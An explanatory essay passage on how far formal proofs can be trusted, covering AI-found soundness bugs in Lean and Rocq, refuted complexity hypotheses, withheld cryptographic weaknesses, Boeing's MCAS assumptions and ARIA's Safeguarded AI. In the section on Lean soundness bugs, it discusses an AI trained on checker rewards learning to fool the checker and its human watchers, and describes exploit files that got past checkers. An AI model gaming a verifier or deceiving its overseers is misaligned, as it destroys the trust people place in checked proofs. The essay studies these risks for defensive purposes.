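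Kobeissi runs Symbolic Software, which sells audits of cryptographic code and in May 2026 released a direct competitor to hpke-rs (Symbolic Software, 2026). The two companies were also quarrelling, and Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and blocked its account. These conflicts are a good reason to be wary of words like "theatre" and of the broadest conclusions. They matter much less for the individual errors, since anyone can put 0 into the decompression formula and get 832. In March, Cryspen fixed two of the ML-DSA bugs and credited their discoverer. Its *Security Policy* now commits it to publishing an advisory for every release that fixes a bug.

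### Removing axioms and auditing the rest

The most thorough remedy is to replace an axiom with a definition. For a 32-bit number x, rotation by n places (from 1 to 31) is

(x shifted left by n) or (x shifted right by 32 − n)

where "or" combines the bits. HACL* already defines rotation in this way. F* can then calculate that rotating 1 by 16 places gives 65,536, and a wrong amount becomes a provable error. The multiplication facts could also have been theorems instead of axioms. Anyone who tried to prove from the faulty definition that multiplying by zero gives zero would have failed and probably noticed the second x.

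Definitions can't replace axioms about what a chip does, but engineers can test those axioms against real chips, much as Arm tested its processor specification. Running the instruction to multiply 3 by 5 would expose the error in the faulty file, which gives 9 where the chip returns 15. Bhargavan reports that Cryspen contributes to such tests and that they sometimes reveal bugs.

Symbolic Software suggests that hax should use Z3 to check whether each "assume" line conflicts with the facts already available in F*. This would expose the Ed25519 example immediately but miss the multiplication error, because Z3 can't use the hidden definition. A test for contradictions therefore has to include the definitions that normal proofs leave out.

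People also need to know which axioms a theorem uses, and Lean has a command that prints them. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* uses this command in automatic tests for a project that proves results about a Stag Hunt, a game in which players do best if they all cooperate but risk losing out if others don't. For each of the project's 56 declarations, a test compares the axioms that Lean prints with the expected list. If a programmer adds a new axiom or leaves a proof unfinished, the list changes and the build fails.

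The project also assumes that an external statement of what a player intends is truthful. Its programmers put this assumption in a separate interface, with an explicit condition for truthfulness. They gave one example that meets the condition and another that violates it, which shows that the condition can be met but doesn't always hold. Stating the assumption separately is useful because Lean's list of axioms doesn't include assumptions written into a theorem's statement.

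A similar audit of libcrux would probably have drawn attention to the admitted claims and the multiplication axioms, but it would not have shown whether they were true, since a list of axioms doesn't distinguish true ones from false ones. Documentation can help by showing what kind of evidence supports each part. For example, a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* for a system called Jolt labels each claim as proven, checked, tested or trusted. It treats a million random multiplications as strong evidence from testing, but not as proof, because they don't cover every pair of numbers.

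None of these lists would have exposed the faulty definition of zero knowledge or the wrong rounding rule in ML-KEM. Lean prints axioms but not definitions, and a wrong definition causes no contradiction unless somebody has also written down what it should imply. A single test with 0 would have revealed the rounding error. To find the fault in the zero-knowledge definition, somebody had to read it and work out what it failed to stop a dishonest Bob from doing.

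## 2026: AI systems search for errors in proof checkers and hardness assumptions

People often defend an axiom by pointing out that nobody has refuted it. The strength of that defense depends on who has tried and how hard, and until recently people with other work to do did most of the searching. In 2026 AI systems found bugs in the programs that check proofs, refuted two hypotheses that computer scientists had long relied on, and discovered weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. An AI system also found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version of it, which many older theorems had assumed.

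### Proofs of contradictions in Rocq and Lean

The worst bugs in a proof checker let it accept a contradiction. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin gave Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models, tips from experts and had it look for such bugs. It found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official kernel. Monniaux and Boulmé had estimated Coq's usual rate at about one critical bug a year.

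On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean proof can include programs that run while Lean reads the file, which is useful for notation and automation. The bug let a malicious program of this kind make the kernel accept any statement, though Lean's release notes explain that such programs could already be used to cheat in cruder ways (Lean, 2026). The developers therefore recommend checking untrusted proofs with Comparator, which exports the proof as plain data and compares its statement with a trusted copy. The bug did not affect Comparator.

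The next bug allowed a Lean file to appear to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the file, which was produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. The bug could get past Comparator, as Lean acknowledged three days later, and the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

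In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, traced this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The old version of nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made it wrongly accept what the file contained there. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had read a recent report of nanoda's bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

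In *Why is it all in the kernel*, on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson, who created Isabelle, pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

In August Lean listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator. In September Lean announced fixes for three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. In one of them, the kernel's result for a query could depend on which queries it had already processed. An OpenAI agent turned the report of that bug into two different exploits. Another bug was in how Lean tracks memory, and exploiting it required a computer with at least 18 gigabytes free.

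At least some of these eight bugs probably already existed in March, when Claude found nothing. Stérin's result for Lean was still useful, but it showed only what one model could find with certain tips, and newer models found more.

This gives little reason to doubt Lean proofs written in good faith, because the July bugs and the three from September all require deliberately constructed input. The bugs matter much more for proposals like Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which an untrusted AI writes the proofs and people rely on the checker to reject bad ones.

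### Checkers that have to agree

Lean's developers responded to the Collatz file by promising to invest in more independent checkers. The reason, according to slides Lean had published in June, is that when two checkers disagree about a proof, one of them must have a bug that its own developers may never have noticed.

If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand false proofs that arise by chance, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a million such proofs gets past both. This calculation doesn't apply to the Collatz file, because whoever built it had fitted it to both checkers, as an attacker would.

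Checkers can also share a mistake. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. In September, nanoda and the official kernel both accepted one of Selsam's bogus proofs, although different people had written the two checkers in different programming languages. Still, a bogus proof has to get past every checker, which is harder than getting past one.

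By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of proof checkers, contained 36. Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. Breitner's first attempt instead justified every step of every proof it checked in a simpler system based on set theory, which made it too slow for practical use. A later checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof that covers everything it accepts. That proof rules out bugs like those of July and also answers the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed. People still have to trust set theory and whatever program checked con-leche's own proof.

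Agreement between kernels doesn't help if a proof relies on something outside them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug that the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's logical definition of one text operation gave a different answer from the compiled program. An optional feature lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so the firm could derive a contradiction and use it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The feature adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom when someone prints the theorem's axioms, which would have warned anyone who checked.

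People who know Lean well disagree about whether a false proof could fool them for long. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two colleagues, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether this will happen within a year. Max wins if an AI-generated proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody finds the flaw for 48 hours.

Max argues that Lean is an attractive source of rewards for companies training AI because it can check proofs automatically, but that an AI that earns the same reward for fooling the checker as for proving the theorem may learn to fool the checker, and perhaps the people watching too. Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks such tricks are brittle. For example, Lean rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz file before it reaches the kernel if someone writes it as ordinary Lean code. Thomas worries more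 about a small trick hidden in millions of lines of code.

Reviewers, including Claude, recognised the Collatz file as a cheat, which supports Thomas's position. But a proof that some controller is safe might not raise the suspicion that a disproof of a famous conjecture does. As of December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

### A verified program and 105 million test runs

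In April, Gopinathan had already used an AI to look for bugs in a verified program, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes. The program, lean-zip, is a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written it and verified it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

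Gopinathan removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code was free of bugs and stop searching. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which test software with many altered inputs, for about 19 hours. The fuzzers completed more than 105 million test runs and led to the discovery of two bugs.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The runtime could set aside far too little memory for an extremely large request. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which didn't check the content size stated in the file and could run out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about that part. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

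Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in CompCert in 2011, and it is strong evidence that proofs remove the kinds of error they cover. However, the tools Claude used mostly detect crashes and misuse of memory, so they were less likely to expose a wrong specification. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would also be true of a program that returned every file unchanged. The evidence that lean-zip does better than that comes from its passing zlib's test suite, not from this theorem.

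### Two hypotheses refuted in October

A bug in a checker takes hours or days to fix. Nobody can fix a false hardness assumption.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map of n places. The classic methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had improved on these methods only slightly, so computer scientists hypothesized that no method can lower the exponent 2 in the first problem or the exponent 3 in the second. They used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard too.

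*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses by giving algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. Claude discovered the key algorithm, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

The speedup has no practical value yet. For a list of a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.01, so the new 3SUM method would take about 1% fewer steps, ignoring its enormous fixed overhead. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But the method still refutes the hypothesis, which ruled out any improvement in the exponent.

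The evidence for the hypotheses had looked good. Earlier in 2026, Kuszmaul, Mathialagan and Vassilevska Williams described the 3SUM hypothesis as a "long-standing barrier". Yet Claude's algorithm adapts one Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Claude's algorithm calculates a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers and skips work needed only for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other identities and failed. So experts had come close, and the identity they were missing had been available for more than forty years.

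The two hypotheses were also refuted together. Researchers had shown by reductions that a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks would give fast methods for both 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, because 3SUM and shortest paths both seemed hard. Claude's algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem quickly, and the same reductions turned it into fast methods for the other two problems and many more. Anyone who had counted the two hypotheses as separate evidence that the triangle problem was hard would have been too confident. Other problems only lost the evidence that they were hard. For instance, nobody now has a good reason to think that finding three points in a line among n points must take about n² steps.

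There had been hints that the 3SUM hypothesis might fail. If only comparisons are counted, 3SUM can be solved with just n(log n)² of them, up to a constant factor. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that no similar result is known for the satisfiability problem behind another leading hypothesis, which survives. This is some reason to trust that hypothesis more, although the argument would be stronger if it had been made before the 3SUM hypothesis failed.

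They found no improvement for versions of 3SUM that ask for four or more numbers, and suggested why these had resisted progress. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd count of numbers from five up, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. The assumptions not refuted in October had survived one more search, but the searchers now had a new technique to use against them.

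### The weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards that NIST has chosen, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

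The companies did not name any algorithm in the announcement. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The government's warnings three days earlier had been hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. These statements could both be true, since a weakness might be serious in theory but take years to exploit. Nobody outside the government could tell whether that was the explanation.

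Anthropic had been much more open earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK is extremely easy to verify. It breaks a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. A modest speed-up, like the one for AES, is harder to confirm. A Lean proof can help, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right theorem.

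When researchers broke SIKE in 2022, cryptographers could soon work out which related schemes were at risk. They cannot do that for the December weaknesses, because they do not know which assumption failed. A company could prove that it has an attack by solving a public challenge without revealing its method, but this would still show others which scheme to attack. Withholding the details was probably right because so many systems still use the affected cryptography, but it means everyone else has to trust the companies and the government about what is safe.

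### An assumption that became a theorem

A search can also end with a proof. For more than a century, mathematicians have proved theorems that begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". In the November proof, this hypothesis says that certain zeros of Dirichlet L-functions lie on a single line. These functions are related to the one in Riemann's original conjecture, and mathematicians use them to study how primes are spread among remainders, such as 1 or 3 after division by 4.

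Gary Miller's primality test of 1976 is a good example of a result that depended on it. To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd, and choose a base a:

1. Calculate the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n.
2. Square the result up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time.
3. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is n − 1, then n passes. Otherwise n is not prime.

A prime n passes the test for every base from 2 to n − 1, but some numbers that aren't prime also pass for some bases. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, and it passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. Miller proved that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every number that isn't prime fails the test for some small base. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same hypothesis, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough. That limit is 116 for 2,047 and about 3.8 million for a 600-digit number.

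If the hypothesis had been false, this test might have classified some composite number as prime. Alpöge and Claude's proof rules that out. The practical benefit is modest, because people usually test a few dozen random bases, which already makes an error extraordinarily unlikely. A slower test that needs no unproved hypothesis has also existed since 2002. Some theorems remain conditional, including Christopher Hooley's 1967 result on a conjecture of Emil Artin, which assumes the hypothesis for a different family of functions.

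Removing an assumption this way still requires trust in the proof's axioms and in the programs that check it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so its logic is about as well supported as the rest of mathematics. The checkers are a bigger concern after the events of the summer. Sutherland compiled the proof's 175,187 files with Lean 4.33.1, one version before the release with which the developers announced the September fixes, so acceptance by that kernel alone would have been weaker evidence. But nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche also accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on an exported copy that contained only data, so any malicious program in the original files could not have interfered.

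Older copies of con-leche and a second verified checker, con-ron, had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. A newer version of con-leche supported that kind of definition and accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Anyone who requires several checkers to agree needs to distinguish a checker that can't process a proof from one that finds an error in it.

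People also have to read the statement being proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement, plus the list of axioms. The line for Riemann's original hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had studied that line for years. The three definitions about Dirichlet L-functions that Miller's theorem needs were written for the release.

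Two of those three cover only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. If they also covered a real part of exactly 0, both would be false, since some of the functions in each definition have zeros there. That mistake would probably have been noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement with a sound checker. Excluding too many zeros would have been more dangerous, because the theorem would have been easier to prove but less useful.

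### What surviving a search is worth

Cryptographers can't expect to remove most of their assumptions this way, because proving them would also prove that P ≠ NP. They have to rely on failed attacks as evidence instead. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much trust. Suppose that an assumption has a chance p of being false, and that a search would expose it with probability c if it were false. If the search finds nothing, then

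chance that it is false = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The following numbers are illustrative. Someone thinks an assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and experts then run a search that would catch 80% of flaws. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. An AI system then runs a search that would catch 90% of the flaws the experts missed. If it also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

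This estimate depends heavily on how many of the flaws that the experts missed the AI would catch. Suppose instead that the AI would catch 90% of all flaws, including every flaw the experts would have caught. The experts miss 20% of flaws, so the AI would catch only half of those. After both searches, the chance of a remaining flaw is about 1.1%, five times as high. An AI trained on the experts' papers might well look in the same places they did.

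No one knows the true value of c either. Before October, most people would have guessed that decades of work on 3SUM had a good chance of exposing any weakness. One way to estimate c is to give the AI assumptions already known to be false, or an old version of a kernel with known bugs, and count how many of the flaws it finds. The model may have read about them in its training data, though, as Kumar's model may have read about the bug in nanoda. Planting new flaws would be better, but they may be easier to find than natural ones.

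The answer also goes out of date. A kernel that withstood Claude Opus 4.6's search for errors in March failed when models searched it in July. Each stronger model may find errors that earlier ones missed, so an assumption that has survived only last year's models has not yet faced the hardest test available.

### When the searchers keep quiet

All of these calculations assume that people learn the result of the search. Suppose the experts have finished, leaving a 2.2% chance that an assumption is false, and we don't know whether a company has run the AI search. If there is an even chance that it ran the search and would announce any flaw it found, hearing no announcement lowers the 2.2% only to 1.2%. If the company would never announce a flaw, the chance stays at 2.2%.

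| What people know | Chance that the assumption is false |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| Experts searched and found nothing | 2.2% |
| An AI then searched for what they missed and reported finding nothing | 0.2% |
| An AI that repeats the experts' search and finds half of what they missed reported nothing | 1.1% |
| Nobody has announced a flaw, with an even chance that a company searched and would announce one | 1.2% |

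The company's own figure is still 2.2% if it hasn't searched, 0.2% if it searched and found nothing, and close to 100% if it found a flaw.

In 2026, Anthropic described its attacks on HAWK and weakened AES in detail and noted that they affected no systems in use. It withheld the attacks on cryptography that people rely on every day. Both decisions are sensible, but if other companies do the same, the absence of published attacks will be weaker evidence of security for widely used schemes than for experimental ones.

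An announcement that names no scheme also raises doubt about many. If one of ten equally likely schemes has a serious flaw, people should give each a 10% chance of being the flawed one, although nine are no worse than before. The companies reduced this problem by ruling out the post-quantum standards because they rest on different mathematics. That difference means these particular weaknesses don't apply to the new standards, but readers can't infer from it how hard the models had tried to break those standards, or whether they had tried at all.

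In July, Green hoped that AI would eventually strengthen the new schemes. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green wrote that in the best case "we gain real confidence" in the problems behind them. Gaining that confidence would require companies to publish their failed searches as well as their successful ones. Reporting a failed search gives attackers little help, and Stérin's experiment shows that a short report can be useful. It named the model, mentioned the experts' tips and gave the results for both proof assistants. A report on a cryptographic scheme would also need to state how much computing the search used and how many planted flaws the same model had found, because nobody can estimate c without those figures.

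## 2019 to 2026: who chooses the assumptions and answers for them

Somebody has to choose how many injuries a year are acceptable, and whether a ten-minute delay to someone's medicine counts as harm. AI systems can search for a flaw in a cipher because the cipher either has one or doesn't, but no search will settle these questions. The chosen answers are assumptions in a safety proof, just as the friction of the floor is.

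### Facts, risk and harm

| Choice | Example for a hospital robot | Who usually decides now | Who might decide instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | How fast people move in the corridor | The manufacturer's engineers, often following a regulator's guidance | Domain experts, who audit models that AI systems help to draft |
| Acceptable risk | How many collisions a year are tolerable | Regulators and standards bodies in industries such as aviation, but mostly the developer in AI | The people who bear the risk, with advice from experts |
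| What counts as harm | Whether making a patient wait is harm | Whoever writes the specification | The people affected, with AI systems that suggest definitions and find hard cases |

In AI development, the same few people often make all these choices. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) calls for the public to have a say at every stage, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing its data, labels and training objectives.

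A decision about risk can easily be mistaken for a statement of fact. A robot moving at 2 m/s needs a gap of 6.7 metres if people might run towards it, but only 2.85 metres if they walk. An engineer who leaves runners out of the world model seems to be stating that nobody runs in the corridor. But an engineer who knows that people sometimes run there, and leaves them out because a 6.7-metre gap would make the robot useless, has accepted a risk on the runners' behalf.

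### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor reported too steep an angle. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

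On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made when it assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake:

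- Pilots will readily recognise the problem and can override it with ordinary control movements, without a special procedure.
- Overriding it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to reduce the force they feel on the controls.
- Trained crews will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing therefore rated the failure "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Aviation regulators commonly allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion. So a factual assumption about pilots also determined how much risk was acceptable. If pilots might not react in time, the same failure could be catastrophic, and the limit would be 10,000 times stricter.

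Boeing tested its assumptions by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, as MCAS would have moved it. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots of flight 610 therefore had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single problem presented in the simulator.

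The assumptions had some basis. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew faced the same false reading, switched off the automatic control of the stabilizer and landed safely. But they switched it off only after MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, which was slower than Boeing had assumed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted Boeing's assessment, but it had also supplied one of the assumptions. Its flight test guide states, "It is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action". Boeing could rely on the guide, and the FAA could check that Boeing had followed it, without either finding out how pilots respond to several alarms at once. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume a correct response partly because they must show that their warnings minimise crew errors, but Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The cryptographers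 behind OCB2 made a similar mistake when they used a theorem without meeting its condition.

The weakness was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely people are to make errors with a particular design. The FAA also delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX examines the conflicts of interest in that arrangement.

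In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX taking every alert into account, other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to warn foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, add those methods to its rules, and develop and then require displays that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

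The request for test methods probably matters most for other safety proofs, because it treats people's reactions as something to measure. But the NTSB could only recommend these changes because, as it told the Senate, it does not regulate or certify anything. The FAA did bring in independent experts to evaluate the redesign of MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

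### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to prove them safe, but that society should decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed.

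In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's behaviour against a world model and a specification. Experts would build the world model with help from AI, and teams of people would audit it. Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risk and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. Dalrymple saw that a method for making AI provably follow any specification would work just as well for a specification that ignored the people affected.

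ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for this social side of the work, about 6% of the programme's budget. Among other things, it asked for a way to find out a society's "risk curve", which gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people. For example, if people will accept an accident that kills 10 or more once in 100 years, the curve would also show how often they will accept one that kills 1,000 or more.

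- If a hundred times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare, the answer is once in 10,000 years.
- If people especially dread large disasters, they might require it to be 100² times as rare, or once in a million years.

Britain has officially used the gentler rule, and the Netherlands the steeper one. No measurement of a chemical plant or an AI system could show which is right.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, six teams won funding. They work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, verification that protects privacy, ways to combine people's safety preferences, and public deliberation about specifications.

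In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall to protect systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

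This change also affected the governance work. The 2024 call had suggested that the organisation running the machine-learning work could write the new decision-making processes into its bylaws, but there will now be no such organisation. A firewall also raises fewer disputes about harm than a system that decides which districts lose power in a shortage.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the change also to countries having become less likely to agree soon on using gatekeepers. Ammann expects AI agents to write far more proofs than people could read. A small checker can test those proofs, so "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people should spend their time on these.

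The plan includes tools to help people state their goals and assumptions, even when the knowledge is tacit or split among several groups, and tools to help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Stakeholders would deliberate about risk, and bargaining methods would combine their preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known. Ammann also wants proofs that one organisation can pass to another, so that a regulator has good reason to believe that a company's proof is about the system the company sells. The scope of a verification claim can be unclear even to careful users, as it was with libcrux.

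Success would mean specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is a good aim but hard to test, because nobody can observe what people would endorse after reflection they haven't done. The 2024 plan was for stakeholders to make go/no-go decisions, but it is now an open question which institutions could hold the technology to account.

### A veto for minorities

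The project on combining preferences, led by Markus Brill, has produced a theory of what it means for a society to consent. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), each person ranks a list of options and marks the ones they find acceptable. A rule then selects the options that society permits, which may be all of them or none.

They give three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple majority vote handles only the first of these. To protect minorities, they adapt a rule that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. A group can block an option if everyone in the group finds it unacceptable and

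share of the options that everyone in the group likes better > 1 − the group's share of the voters

Suppose ten people judge ten rules for how a robot may move through a corridor. Seven accept all ten. The other three walk with crutches, all rank the rules in the same order, and find the bottom two unacceptable because those let the robot move fastest. In a majority vote, every rule passes by at least seven votes to three. Under the veto rule, the three can block any rule they find unacceptable if they prefer more than 70% of the list to it. They prefer eight of the ten rules to the second worst and nine to the worst, so they can block both.

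Dong and colleagues recommend a variant in which the minority's power also depends on how many people approve of the options it wants to block. They tested various rules on five datasets, including elections, ethical judgements about AI and moral dilemmas. Rules that could in theory violate one of the three principles also violated it in the data.

These rules make it possible to state exactly who blocked an option and why, which is an advantage over a committee's verdict. But the simple veto rule depends heavily on who writes the list. If a developer adds ten options that everyone ranks last, the people with crutches prefer only eight or nine of the 20 to each of the fast rules. That is at most 45%, so they can no longer block either one. Short lists also weaken small groups. With ten options, a group that makes up 10% of the voters or less can't block anything on its own.

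No way of combining preferences is neutral. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting groups by population, weighting them equally and protecting whoever fares worst express different values. It recommends that researchers report who set a safety limit and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, should decide how much weight each group gets, though somebody would still have to choose the council.

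### Comparing a specification with what people meant

Even if everyone agrees on what they want, someone has to write it as a formula. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes this difficulty for ordinary programs. A user asks an AI to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or remove every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). The AI can write a program for either and prove that it meets a matching specification.

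Only the user knows which meaning is right, but examples can expose many mistakes in a specification. Lahiri tests whether a specification is sound, meaning it accepts correct answers, and complete, meaning it rejects wrong ones. To measure completeness, a tool alters correct answers and counts how many of the altered answers the specification rejects.

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It requires that everything in the answer appears in both lists and that nothing in it repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3].

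| Answer | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |

GPT-4's specification left out the requirement that everything in both lists must appear in the answer, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Across the whole evaluation, the automatic tests found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

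A system called TiCoder has an AI write several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and they found the work less demanding. The effect is large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

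Other results are more mixed. AI models wrote conditions from plain-language descriptions, and these caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in large Java projects. The 3DGen system turned the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 data formats, and another tool used these descriptions to generate provably correct code for reading the formats. Lahiri lists seven open problems, including how to specify a change to existing software and how to choose the few questions most worth asking.

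TiCoder's method could suit safety specifications. Passive safety allows a robot to stop suddenly in front of a trolley that can't avoid hitting it, but passive friendly safety forbids this. Few nurses would want to compare the two formulas, but any nurse could watch a simulation of that collision and say whether it is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise suggest that AI systems could criticise specifications and generate cases where two of them differ. But the method can't reveal a problem shared by every candidate specification. If none of them mentions patients on drips, the robot may be allowed to roll over a tube, and no question about tubes will come up.

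### When AI systems draft the axioms

Reviewers can catch some errors in an AI's axioms fairly reliably. An engineer would notice a braking force with the wrong sign or a walking speed of 15 m/s. Omissions are much harder to see, as the "strong" specification shows. Reviewers also pay less attention as the list gets longer. Someone who reads 20 axioms may think about each one, but probably won't if there are 20,000.

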